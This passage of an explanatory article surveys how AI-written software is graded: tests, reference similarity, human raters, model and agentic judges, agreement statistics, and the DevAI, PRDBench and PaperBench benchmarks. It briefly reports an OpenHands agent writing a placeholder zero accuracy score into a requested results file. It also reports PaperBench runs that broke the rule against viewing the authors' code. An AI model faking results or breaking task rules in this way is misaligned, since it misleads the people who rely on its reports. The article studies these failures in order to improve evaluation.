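# Judging AI-generated software when many different programs would be correct

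## Software tasks with many right answers, and the ways to grade them

Language models now write whole applications from a few sentences of instruction, and the people who build or buy those models need to know whether the applications are any good. Such a request is an open-ended software task, meaning that many different programs would satisfy it. Researchers grade the results with automated tests, comparisons against a solution they already accept, human raters and, increasingly, other language models. Some of these models only read the code, while others start the program and use it. Much of the research measures how often automated graders agree with people.

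A user might ask for a habit tracker that lets them add a habit, mark it done for the day and see the current streak. One developer writes a checklist with a box beside each habit. Its "Add habit" button calls a function named add_habit, and a counter holds the streak. Another developer writes a calendar grid with a "New" button that calls a method named create to store the habit. This program calculates the streak from the saved dates whenever the page loads. Both apps do what the user asked. They are functionally equivalent, meaning that they serve the same purpose although their appearance and code differ.

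Suppose a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them) has grading built around the checklist app. A unit test, a short program that calls one piece of code and checks the result, imports add_habit. The calendar app has no function of that name, so the test stops with an error before checking anything. The calendar app also gets a low similarity score, which measures how much text the two programs share. A scripted browser test fails because it can't find a button labelled "Add habit" to click. Each of these results is a false fail, meaning that a working program was rejected. If the grading had been built around the calendar app, the checklist app would have failed instead. The opposite error is a false pass. For example, a test that adds a habit and looks for its name on the screen will pass an app that loses every habit when the user reloads the page.

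### Tests

Tests cost little to run, and a failed test usually shows where the fault is. But tests can assume details that a correct program need not share, such as function names, and this problem occurs even in benchmarks used across the industry. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem, changes the code, and passes if the new code succeeds on hidden tests from the original project. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these tasks by experienced engineers. In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so many valid solutions fail on the import. The engineers found tests that enforce such unstated details in 35.5% of the audited tasks, and tests for extra functionality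 missing from the description in another 18.8%. These percentages are not a reliable estimate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and bad tests are one reason a model keeps failing.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation in a post, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to 8 July 2026. The post estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Human reviewers named tests that cover too little, and so pass incomplete fixes, as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while OpenAI's model-driven review put the figure at 4.1%. OpenAI attributes the overly strict tests to programmers writing them to validate one particular change without considering other ways to make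 it.

The usual remedy is to publish the names. In *Zero2Repo* (2026), a benchmark in which a model builds a whole code repository from scratch, each task comes with an interface contract that fixes the functions a user of the program will call, and hidden tests check what those functions do. *Relic* (2026) states the rule that a benchmark may hide its test instances but not its requirements. If the specification asks for correct handling of JSON files, it is fair to test with a JSON file that the model has never seen. If it asks for JSON and CSV, it is unfair to test with a YAML file. If it asks for an error log, a test should not insist on one exact wording that was never published. In *SWE-InfraBench* (2026), which covers code for configuring cloud services, a reviewer considers whether other reasonable implementations would pass each test and, if not, whether to loosen the test or make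 the prompt more explicit. These measures help, but every name in a contract takes one decision away from the developer, so building a habit tracker to a full contract is no longer a very open-ended task.

Tests of behaviour, however well written, also cannot distinguish between two programs with the same outputs, even if only one of them could be maintained. Suppose the user would accept the code of only three in ten of the correctly behaving programs a model tends to write. *Skeleton Coding* (2026) proves that no number of tests on outputs can then raise the chance of an acceptable program above 30%, because all ten get the same result on every such test.

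### Similarity to a reference solution

A reference solution is one accepted implementation of the task, which serves as a yardstick although others would also be correct. The oldest automatic scores, such as BLEU, count the short word sequences that an output shares with the reference. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, illustrate the difficulty with the task of swapping two integers. The reference copies one value into a temporary variable; another answer uses a chain of exclusive-or operations and no temporary variable at all. Both swap the numbers, and they have almost no text in common. (They also part ways in one odd case: if a caller passes the same variable twice, the exclusive-or version sets it to zero. Whether two programs are equivalent depends on the inputs one cares about.)

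Newer scores turn both programs into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measure the distance between them. In *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation*, Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2025) criticize both the older and newer scores for treating similarity as correctness. Early benchmarks for web pages also measured similarity, according to *WebCraftBench* (2026), by comparing pixels, text or page elements with a reference design. This grading took few resources and was repeatable, but it never tested the application by using it.

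### Human raters and model judges

People can recognise a working habit tracker however its buttons are labelled, and *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) calls human judges the most trusted standard, especially for subjective qualities. They are also slow, expensive and inconsistent with one another. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a teaching example in which five obstetricians sort 20 fetal heart traces into normal and abnormal. Any two of them agree on 73% of the traces on average. Without one doctor, who calls 60% of the traces abnormal, the average rises to 88%. The natural baseline for a machine judge is how often people agree with each other. A machine that matches people 75% of the time is doing well if people match each other 73% of the time, but badly if they match 95% of the time.

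A plain judge is a language model that grades from the material it receives and gathers nothing more. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write it as a single function:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the output under judgment, such as the source code of the calendar app. C is the accompanying context, which includes the user's request, a list of criteria, and perhaps screenshots or a reference solution. J is the model, and ŷ is its verdict, which may be a score, a preference or a written critique. A plain judge handles differences in naming well, since a model that reads the code can recognize that create and add_habit do the same job, but it cannot determine whether the button works. *WebCraftBench* warns that evaluating from source code and the opening screen may give credit for a feature that no user could reach in the running program.

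Grading is reference-based if C contains a reference solution and reference-free if it does not. Zhou and colleagues use both, and in one of their prompts they ask the model whether the new program is equivalent to the reference. A program equivalent to a correct one is very probably correct, but a program that is not equivalent may be correct too, so a judge that fails every non-equivalent program will produce the same false fails as the similarity score.

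An agentic judge collects its own evidence before it decides. You and colleagues describe it with four formulas:

aₜ ∼ π(· | sₜ)

oₜ = Ω(aₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

ŷ = g(s_T)

The letter t counts the steps. The state sₜ is the information the judge has at step t, and the starting state s₀ contains the output and the initial context, which is all a plain judge has. The policy π is the rule for choosing the next action aₜ based on that state, and ∼ means the choice may involve chance, as a language model's outputs do. Ω stands for whatever responds to the action, such as a browser or a file system, and oₜ is the resulting observation. The update u adds the action and the observation to the state, and the loop repeats. After T steps, g turns the final state into the verdict ŷ. With the calendar app, the judge might open the page, find the button labelled "New", add a habit called "Read", reload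 the page and look for "Read" again. The reload would expose the app that loses all its data, a fault a plain judge could only suspect from the code.

You et al. define agent-as-a-judge broadly. Their definition includes a judge that runs a fixed set of tests before deciding and one that revises its score after reading another judge's critique, but it excludes several judges that score separately and then vote. For software, the relevant sense is narrower, with the evaluator itself reading files, running code or clicking through the app. Yu traces the approach to DevAI, a benchmark of 55 AI-development tasks.

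Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications*, built such a loop for web applications because ordinary browser scripts require the tester to know the implementation in advance. At each turn, a model reads a structured description of the current page, the feature under test, the suggested steps, the expected outcome and the record so far. It then either writes the next browser command or returns "pass", "fail" or "partial". If it reaches the maximum number of turns without a verdict, the feature counts as failed, so a model that cannot navigate a working app produces a false fail.

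Bad instructions can still mislead a judge that uses the app. In one case from *You Don't Know Until You Click* (2025), the test told the agent to click a title, but the details page opened through "read more", so the agent marked a working feature as failed. A checklist can also miss problems it doesn't cover. *WebCraftBench* describes a recent benchmark, Cookie-Bench, that drops the checklist and lets the agent plan its own visit from the user's request. This widens the search but makes it harder to be sure that two apps were tested the same way. In the comparison by You and colleagues, agentic judges showed no consistent advantage.

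### Scores, comparisons and rubrics

A human or automated judge can give a verdict in several forms. In pointwise grading, the judge scores one output alone. In pairwise comparison, it sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie. With pairwise comparison, the judge doesn't have to decide what a 7 out of 10 means, but the result doesn't show whether either app works, and the order of presentation can affect it. When Wang and colleagues swapped the positions of two answers to programming tasks, even the judges built on large models often changed their verdict.

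A rubric breaks the question up. It is a written list or tree of criteria, each of which the judge marks separately, usually as pass or fail, before a formula combines the marks into a score. For the habit tracker, one criterion might be that a new habit survives a reload and another that the streak returns to zero after a missed day. Good criteria describe results and leave the route open. "The user can add a habit" admits both apps, while "the page has an Add habit button" brings back the scripted browser test in plain English. (The streak criterion is itself debatable, since the request never said what a missed day should do.)

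### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to grasp and easy to inflate. Suppose that a human and a judge each mark 100 criteria, that each passes 90, and that they both pass 84 and both fail 4. They agree on 88. But two raters who passed 90% of criteria at random would also agree often, on 0.9 × 0.9 of the criteria by passing together and on 0.1 × 0.1 by failing together, which makes 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement pₒ gets beyond this chance agreement pₑ, as a share of the distance it could have covered:

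κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In a second example, both raters pass 50 criteria instead of 90 and still disagree on 12, so each passes six that the other fails.

| | 90 passes each | 50 passes each |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 84 | 44 |
| Both fail | 4 | 44 |
| Disagreements | 12 | 12 |
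| Raw agreement | 88% | 88% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| F1 for passes | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| F1 for fails | 0.40 | 0.88 |

The low kappa on the left reflects real disagreement, since the judge passed six of the ten criteria that the human failed. A judge that passed every criterion would reach 90% raw agreement, two points higher than this judge, but its kappa would be 0. Skews this large occur in practice. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compares how the failures of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models sort into stages over 7,763 cases and reports 95.1% raw agreement, 93.0% agreement expected by chance, and a kappa of 0.29.

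Statisticians dispute whether kappa is fair in such cases. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it for deliberately lopsided data, citing the "high agreement but low kappa" paradox, and reports other coefficients alongside raw agreement. One of them, PABAK, sets chance agreement at 50% whatever the raters do, which gives 0.76 for both columns of the table. Another, Gwet's AC1, gives 0.85 for the left-hand column. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains that the data alone can't settle the dispute, because "chance" always means a particular model of how raters would behave if they had nothing in common. Replacing kappa with AC1 changes that model, so the new number measures something different. For software, the choice depends in practice on which mistakes matter. If failures are rare and the purpose of grading is to find them, kappa's lower score is useful because it reflects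 the six missed failures.

Precision, recall and F1 do this more directly, as long as the reader knows which verdict is being counted. For fails, precision is the share of the judge's fails that the human also failed, and recall is the share of the human's fails that the judge caught. In the left-hand column both are 4 out of 10, so F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.40. If passes are counted instead, F1 is 0.93 for the same judge on the same criteria. Vanbelle and colleagues call F1 the proportion of positive agreement. They also show how uncertain an estimate from a small sample can be, with an example in which two doctors who agree on 17 of 20 traces have a kappa of 0.69 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.38 to 1.00.

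Scores on a scale need other measures. Pearson correlation shows how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and ranges from −1 to 1. Spearman correlation does the same with ranks, so only the order counts. If a human gives four apps 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 10, Spearman is 1 and Pearson is 0.89. Neither measure drops if a judge scores every app too high by the same amount. Scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 from the judge would correlate perfectly with the human's 1, 2, 3 and 4.

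Intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items, can detect the generosity. Its consistency version ignores a constant gap between raters, while its absolute-agreement version counts the gap as disagreement. In this example, they are 1 and 0.77 respectively. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both, because a difference between them shows that one rater is systematically harsher or milder.

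Wang and colleagues graded programming tasks by hand and measured how well plain judges and text-matching scores agreed with those grades, using Pearson correlation on a scale where 100 is perfect. For translating code between programming languages, the best judge reached 81.32, far above the 34.23 of ChrF++, one of the best text-matching scores. For generating code from a description, which is closer to building an app, the figures were 68.51 and 64.92, a smaller gap than a judge that understands programs should have achieved.

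Item-level agreement between raters concerns single outputs or criteria, while system-level agreement concerns the ranking of the models that produced the outputs. A judge that wrongly fails one app in ten, whichever model wrote it, will often rank the models correctly but still be unreliable on any particular app. Yu cites Spearman correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 between GPT-4's judgments and aggregate human preferences about chat responses. Figures like these are useful to a company choosing a model, but not to a user who wants to know whether a particular habit tracker works.

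### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) links low reliability to random error and low validity to systematic error. A judge that passes any app with a tidy code layout may return the same verdicts on every run. Averaging repeated runs will not correct this mistake, because it is the same each time.

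Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested this with two kinds of edit: harmless edits, which leave what is being judged unchanged and so should not affect the verdict, and edits that should change the verdict. For the habit tracker, renaming a button would be harmless, but deleting the line that saves the data should turn a pass into a fail. The experiment used scientific claims that might overreach their evidence, and human annotators decided which edits mattered. Across seven model judges, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. A high score on harmless edits does not show that a judge can detect changes that matter, because a judge that always gave the same verdict would score perfectly on the harmless edits and zero on the rest.

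The 31.9% figure may not hold for software, where a deleted line may be easier to spot than a missing "may" in a sentence. The warning about agreement figures is more likely to apply. Chen and colleagues also trained simple predictors using only surface features of two responses, such as their length, and these reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a well-known set of chat comparisons. A judge could therefore agree with people on many items by using the same cues, without assessing the content.

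## DevAI: an agent that checks a written list of requirements

Researchers at Meta and at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, created the DevAI benchmark, to which Yu traces the use of agents as judges. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) turned each request into a written list of requirements and had a model-driven judge search the finished project for evidence on each one. At the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, they reported about 90% agreement with human experts, compared with about 70% for a plain judge. They also concluded that their judge was as reliable as their human raters. Other researchers have since taken up the approach, and Shi, Wang and colleagues have built *AJ-Bench*, a benchmark that tests agentic judges themselves.

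### The tasks

DevAI has 55 small AI-development tasks of the kind a company might give to a research engineer. Each consists of a request in plain English, a list of requirements (365 in total) and some softer preferences (125 in total). In one task, the user wants a program that recognizes emotion in speech, trained on a public set of recordings. One of its seven requirements is that the code for loading the recordings is in src/data_loader.py, another is that the program saves its recognition accuracy in results/metrics/recognition_accuracy.txt, and the last is that users can upload audio to a local web service.

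Many requirements depend on others. The program can't measure its accuracy until it has extracted features from the audio, so the accuracy requirement lists feature extraction as a prerequisite. Zhuge and colleagues therefore count the requirements met in two ways, either judging each one by itself or giving credit only if its prerequisites are also met. They don't grade how accurate the trained model is, because developers could easily overfit to tasks this small and well studied.

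Three open-source developer agents, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, attempted every task. In these systems, a language model plans, writes and runs code on its own. All three used GPT-4o and had 30 minutes per task. By the human experts' final count, MetaGPT met 22% of the requirements when each was judged individually, GPT-Pilot 45% and OpenHands 43%. When a requirement counts only if its prerequisites are also met, the figures fall to 7%, 29% and 29%. GPT-Pilot and OpenHands each completed one of the 55 tasks in full, and MetaGPT completed none.

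### How the judge reaches a verdict

Zhuge and colleagues designed eight modules for the judge and kept five. Here is how those five would handle the accuracy requirement in the speech task:

1. The graph module maps the workspace, meaning the folder the developer agent left behind, with its files, code modules and dependencies.
2. The locate module gives a language model the requirement and the map, and gets back at most five file paths. Here the obvious one is recognition_accuracy.txt.
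3. The read module opens those files. It can handle 33 formats, including images and video.
4. The retrieve module searches the trajectory, a log of the developer agent's reasoning, its actions and the computer's responses. It looks for the latest steps that ran, loaded or saved the relevant files, and extracts any errors.
5. The ask module hands the collected evidence and the requirement to a language model, which answers "satisfied" or "unsatisfied" and gives a short reason that points to specific code, data or output.

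A file with the right name is weak evidence that the agent met a requirement. In an OpenHands run that the paper reproduces, the user asked for an object detector and a file with its performance scores. The agent wrote code that sets the main accuracy score to zero, with a comment that a real calculation should replace it, and then writes the zero to the requested file. A judge that only checked for the file would wrongly pass this work, but one that also read the code or the log might notice the problem.

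Zhuge and colleagues chose the modules by running an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes parts of a system to see which ones help. On the OpenHands projects, the ask module alone agreed with the experts on 65.0% of requirements. Adding graph raised agreement to 76.0%, then read raised it to 82.2% and locate to 90.4%. Adding a search module, which fetched the three code snippets that best matched the requirement, lowered it to 86.1%. The projects were so small that a model could usually read all the code at once, so the snippets mostly added noise. The retrieve module made little difference on OpenHands (90.2%), but it raised agreement from 83.9% to 86.6% on GPT-Pilot's projects and from 88.5% to 92.1% on MetaGPT's.

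The other two rejected modules were meant to make the judge more like an agent. Adding a planning module to choose the next action lowered agreement to 88.5%, apparently because unstable plans led to inconsistent evidence. Adding a memory of earlier verdicts lowered it further, to 88.0%. Zhuge and colleagues suspect that passing one requirement made the judge too likely to pass others that depended on it.

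Without its planner, the judge that popularized the term "agent-as-a-judge" is a fairly limited agent. A model selects which files and log entries to read, but the order of the steps is fixed, and none of the five modules runs the program or opens the web service. Later judges, such as the one in RealDevWorld, do use the application.

The ablation also used the same OpenHands projects and expert verdicts as one of the main results. Choosing modules by their score on those projects inflates the final score on them. The effect is probably small, since agreement is about as high on MetaGPT's projects, which had less influence on the design.

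### Three raters and a debate

The human raters were three AI experts, all authors of the paper. In the first round they worked separately with minimal instructions, and grading the output of all three developer agents took them 58 hours in total. Any two raters disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements, depending on the pair and which agent's projects they were grading.

The notes they wrote afterwards explain some of this. The rater code-named 38bb ran the code where possible, cn9o judged it by reading alone, and 231a noted that there was no need to run it. They also handled ambiguity differently. If a program failed a requirement only because an earlier one had failed, 38bb graded the rest as if a minimal version of the missing piece existed. Rater cn9o read requirements literally but was lenient about vague ones.

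In the second round, the three evaluators debated their disagreements until they reached a consensus on every requirement. This took 9.5 hours each, or 28.5 hours of labour in total. cn9o's first-round verdicts differed from the consensus on 23.8% of GPT-Pilot's requirements, while a majority vote of the three evaluators' first-round verdicts would have differed on 6.0%.

### Agreement with the consensus

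The table shows how often each judge matched the consensus, with and without access to the trajectory logs. Cohen's kappa, in brackets, is calculated from the published agreement and pass rates. The paper gives no pass rates for individual humans, so their kappas are missing.

| | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing every requirement | 77.9% (0) | 55.2% (0) | 57.1% (0) |
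| Plain judge, no logs | 84.2% (0.52) | 65.3% (0.25) | 60.4% (0.11) |
| Plain judge, with logs | 68.9% (0.18) | 71.9% (0.42) | 70.8% (0.40) |
| Agentic judge, no logs | 88.5% (0.68) | 83.9% (0.68) | 90.4% (0.80) |
| Agentic judge, with logs | 92.1% (0.78) | 86.6% (0.73) | 90.2% (0.80) |
| Rater 38bb | 92.6% | 91.0% | 89.9% |
| Rater 231a | 92.1% | 87.4% | 89.1% |
| Rater cn9o | 83.3% | 76.2% | 78.2% |
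| Majority of the three | 95.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% |

Most requirements went unmet, so a judge that marked all of MetaGPT's requirements as failed, without looking at the work, would reach 78% agreement. That is higher than the plain judge's agreement when it had the logs. Zhuge and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also plot precision against recall.

The agentic judge's advantage is larger after allowing for the imbalance. On OpenHands, without logs, the raw figures are 90% for the agentic judge and 60% for the plain judge, but the plain judge got most of its 60% by failing nearly everything. The published rates imply that it passed about 27 of the 157 requirements that the experts had passed, while the agentic judge passed about 139. Without logs, the plain judge also ranked MetaGPT first of the three on requirements considered individually, whereas the experts had ranked it last by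 a wide margin. Collecting the right evidence clearly helped, however one interprets the comparison with humans.

The agentic judge was also inexpensive. It used $30.58 of model calls and took about two hours, while the plain judge used $29.63 and took 11 minutes. Zhuge and colleagues put the human evaluation at $1,297.50, or 86.5 hours at $15 an hour. That wage is very low for AI experts, but the total also covers three people and a debate. One person grading alone took about 19 hours, or $290 at the same wage, so replacing a single rater with the agentic judge would save roughly 90% of the cost. The paper's figure of almost 98% is for replacing the whole panel.

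### Is the judge as reliable as a person?

With the logs, the agentic judge beat the average of the three raters on all three sets of projects. Without them, it fell about one point below the average on MetaGPT and GPT-Pilot but stayed ahead on OpenHands. The version without logs is more realistic, since Zhuge and colleagues had to collect the logs with their own recording code and describe such data as nearly inaccessible in practice. The average is also easy to beat, because cn9o's low score pulls it down. The judge beat all three individual raters only on OpenHands, where with the logs it beat 38bb by a single requirement. A majority vote of the raters beat the judge on all three sets.

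Using the consensus as the standard probably favours the human raters over the judge. Each rater helped to write it, so anyone who argued well in the debate could bring it closer to their own first-round verdicts, whereas the judge had no part in it. A fourth expert from outside the group would be a fairer comparison and might well have agreed with the consensus less often than 38bb or 231a did.

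There is also a bias in the other direction, because two of the three raters worked mainly by reading code and logs, as the judge does. If a program's code looks right but the program crashes on launch, those two raters and the judge could all pass it, and this would count as agreement. The third rater, 38bb, did run code and could correct such mistakes in the debate, but only by catching them and persuading the other two.

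Agreement on single requirements also doesn't guarantee agreement on whole projects. The experts found that GPT-Pilot had fully solved one task, while the judge found three. These numbers are tiny, but the problem is general. If a program fails only one requirement and the judge wrongly marks that requirement as met, the whole task counts as solved.

The largest reservation concerns the tasks. DevAI requests tell the developer where to save outputs, which Zhuge and colleagues say they did to make evaluation possible. A developer who saved the recognition accuracy in a differently named file would fail that requirement. This is fair by the rule in *Relic*, but the fixed file names narrow the task just as an interface contract does. They also make judging easier, since the locate module, which gave the last big gain in the ablation, works on requirements that usually name the file to open.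 Subjective wishes, such as making a stylized image "visually appealing", were listed as preferences, which the agreement figures don't cover.

*PersonaCodeBench* (2026), a more recent study, evaluates coding agents on more personal requirements, in interactive sessions driven by user personas. An automated assessor decides whether the agent has met each user's requirements. In a blinded check, two software engineers independently reviewed 148 of these decisions, and a separate step settled their disagreements. The assessor agreed with the result 71.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.47. Agreement was 77.2% on the simpler question of whether to accept or reject. The setting differs from DevAI in too many ways to say how much of the gap is due to the requirements, but evidently not every judge with a checklist will reach 90% agreement.

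The 2024 figures are also dated, because they describe verdicts on developer agents that failed more than half the requirements. Fu and colleagues, whose benchmark is described next, obtained a DevAI score of 73.0% for Anthropic's Claude Code. When agents are that strong, most requirements are met, so raw agreement makes a lenient judge, rather than a harsh one, look more accurate than it is.

### PRDBench: the same idea with commands to run

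*Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-driven Annotation and Evaluation* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to more ordinary software. Its benchmark, PRDBench, has 50 Python projects in 20 domains. Each comes with a product requirement document (PRD), the kind of specification a product manager gives to a development team. The PRDs average 105 lines. In one project, the program must choose the site of a logistics centre that supplies McDonald's stores in the Chinese province of Anhui.

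Language models wrote most of the benchmark. They first expanded each seed idea into a PRD and an outline of the tests, each with inputs to prepare, an action to perform and an expected result. A coding agent then wrote a scaffold, a draft program with the main modules and interfaces, and used it to turn the outline into exact criteria with commands, input files and expected outputs. Human annotators ran the tests, compared the expected results with the PRD and sent problems back to the agent until none remained. Finally, Fu and colleagues removed the scaffold so the developer agents being tested would have to write the program themselves. The human work took about eight hours per project and required only undergraduate-level knowledge.

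PRDBench has 1,262 criteria of three types: 409 unit tests, 729 checks that type commands into a terminal, and 124 comparisons of output files. For the logistics project, a unit test checks that the proposed site has a longitude between 115 and 120 degrees and a latitude between 30 and 35 degrees. A file comparison checks that a chart shows the stores in blue and the site in red. PRDBench's judge, EvalAgent, runs the program, whereas DevAI's judge does not. EvalAgent executes the command, reads the output (passing images to a second model) and gives a score of 0, 1 or 2.

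To test EvalAgent, two annotators scored 16 submissions from different projects on a total of 282 criteria. EvalAgent's score matched theirs exactly on 81.56% of the criteria. In 43 of the 52 disagreements, one side gave the top score and the other gave zero. Agreement was lowest on unit tests, at 79.44%, which is odd because EvalAgent only has to run a ready-made test and report the outcome. Agreement also varied from 0% to 100% between projects. Fu and colleagues blame errors on one criterion that can affect later ones in the same project.

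In an extended version of the paper, Fu and colleagues replaced EvalAgent's general-purpose model with one they had trained for the job. They collected 2,147 evaluations by a large model, kept the 911 that matched human scores and used tools sensibly, and trained a smaller model on them. The resulting judge, PRDJudge, matched human scores on 91.75% of criteria for developer agents it had seen in training and 92.69% for new ones. Without the training, the same small model reached 55.46% on the new ones. The corresponding human figure was 95.83%. PRDJudge gave the same score in all three repeated runs on 94% of the criteria. The training submissions covered 11 developer agents with eight projects each, drawn from a pool of 50, so PRDJudge had probably been trained on most of the projects and their criteria, even when the developer agents were new.

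These figures come from the standard setting, where the developer agents receive the criteria along with the PRD and must build a program that the listed commands can run. This gives them little freedom in how users and tests reach their code. Fu and colleagues also tried a free setting, which is much closer to an open-ended task. The developer sees only the PRD, and the judge rewrites the tests to fit the program the developer built. The grades changed a good deal in this setting.

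| Developer agent | Fixed interfaces | Free development |
|---|---|---|
| CodeX | 56.2% | 52.7% |
| GPT-5 with basic tools | 55.8% | 55.4% |
| Claude with basic tools | 45.5% | 56.2% |
| Qwen Code | 39.6% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder with basic tools | 37.6% | 56.3% |
| Claude Code | 36.6% | 48.3% |
| Gemini CLI | 16.4% | 37.1% |
| Gemini with basic tools | 14.3% | 28.3% |

The first version of the paper calls the ranking fairly stable, but that is true only of the bottom three. CodeX drops from first to fifth, and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.55. The two agents that rise to the top both use Qwen3-Coder, as does EvalAgent. This may be a coincidence, or a judge may adapt tests more easily to code written in its own style. The scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations from a real difference in skill. In the extended version, Fu and colleagues say they cannot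 tell a developer's mistakes from the judge's failures to adapt the tests, and they recommend the fixed setting for benchmarking. They claim agreement with humans above 90% only for fixed interfaces.

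## PaperBench and Paper2Code: grading code that reproduces a research paper

DevAI and PRDBench wrote their own task requirements. Two other benchmarks start from a published machine-learning paper and require code that reproduces it. The paper fixes the method and the results but leaves most decisions about the code to the programmer. In one reinforcement-learning paper, for example, a network rescales each reward to between 0 and 1, multiplies it by 32 and rounds down, which sorts the rewards into bins. A programmer can write this as a single line or as a separate class, in any file and under any name. Papers also leave out details, especially about preparing data, so two programmers may fill the same gap differently and both be faithful to the text.

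The authors' own repository is only one way of writing the code, and it may have faults of its own. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, found that such repositories are often incomplete or contain bugs. Many papers have no public code at all. Seo, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Paper2Code*, looked for GitHub links in the abstracts of papers accepted at three leading conferences in 2024 and found them in only 19.5%. (Some authors put the link elsewhere, so the true share is probably higher.)

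PaperBench grades code against a very detailed rubric instead of a reference solution. Paper2Code asks a model for one overall score, with or without showing it the authors' code.

### PaperBench's rubric trees

OpenAI's PaperBench uses 20 papers from ICML 2024. An AI agent receives a paper and some clarifications from its authors, but not the rubric, and it may not look at the authors' code. (Ten of 646 runs broke this rule and scored zero.) The agent must deliver a repository with a reproduce.sh script, which the benchmark then runs on a fresh machine.

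Two engineers drafted each rubric, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's authors corrected it over several rounds. This took weeks per paper. The rubric is a tree with a broad statement at the top, such as "the core contributions of the paper have been reproduced", and narrower ones on the branches below. The engineers kept dividing the statements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The judge marks the statements at the ends of the branches, called leaves, as pass or fail. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves, with between 69 and 1,963 in each.

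There are three types of leaf. The instructions to the agents illustrate them with a toy paper that counts the letter r in "strawberry":

- Code Development (3,674 leaves): the source code contains a correct program for counting the letter.
- Execution (4,076 leaves): reproduce.sh ran that program successfully.
- Result Match (566 leaves): the output file gives the answer 3.

In principle, Result Match leaves would be enough, because replicating a paper means matching its results. The other two types give agents credit for partial progress.

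Involving a paper's authors settles many ambiguities about what matters in it, but Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other versions of the rubric would be just as valid.

### From leaf verdicts to a score

Every statement in the tree has a weight, which reflects its importance relative to its siblings. A passed leaf scores 1 and a failed leaf scores 0. Each parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores:

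s(parent) = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here sᵢ is the score of child i and wᵢ is its weight. The calculation repeats up to the top of the tree. Suppose a paper proposes a new way to train an image classifier, and its rubric has three branches with weights of 1, 3 and 2.

| Branch (weight) | Leaf (weight) | Verdict | Share of final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data (1) | Images split as in the paper (1) | Pass | 16.7% |
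| Method (3) | New loss function implemented (2) | Pass | 33.3% |
| Method (3) | Learning-rate schedule implemented (1) | Fail | 16.7% |
| Experiment (2) | Training completed (1) | Pass | 8.3% |
| Experiment (2) | New method beats the old one (3) | Fail | 25.0% |

The data branch scores 1, the method branch scores 2/3, and the experiment branch scores 1/4. The final score is (1 × 1 + 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/4) / 6, or 58.3%.

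The last column shows how much each verdict affects the score. If the judge wrongly passed the final leaf, the score would rise by 25 points to 83.3%, but a mistake about whether training completed would change it by only 8.3 points. A judge's error rate over all leaves therefore doesn't directly give the error in the final score.

Unlike DevAI, PaperBench doesn't record which criteria depend on which. The order of the leaves roughly indicates these dependencies, since later leaves tend to build on earlier ones, but an agent can earn credit for a later leaf after failing the one it depends on. Starace and colleagues suggest adding a dependency graph as future work. WebDevJudge, a benchmark of web pages, also uses rubric trees.

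### How the judge selects files

The judge, SimpleJudge, grades one leaf at a time. It receives the paper, the authors' clarifications, the leaf, some of the criteria before it in the tree, and files from the submission. For some papers, it also receives reference notes that the agent did not receive.

The files the judge sees depend on the type of leaf. For Code Development, it sees documentation, source code and reproduce.sh. For Execution, it also sees the log from running the script. For Result Match, it sees the log and the output files created during the run, but no source code apart from the script. A program that printed the published numbers could therefore pass a Result Match leaf, although the judge should catch it when grading the code leaves.

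The judge reads all the relevant files if they fit into its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). Otherwise, it ranks the files by relevance to the leaf, using only their names, and reads at most the top ten. The judge then writes down what a correct solution would look like, compares the files with that description, and gives a 0 or a 1 with its reasons.

The judge is told that it has received all the submission's files and should treat anything missing as a failure, but in a large repository it doesn't receive them all. If the right code is in a file with an uninformative name, the judge may never open it and will then wrongly record a failure.

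SimpleJudge is close to a plain judge because it picks files once and can't select more later. But the benchmark runs the submitted code, so the judge has evidence of what the code did.

### JudgeEval: testing the judge

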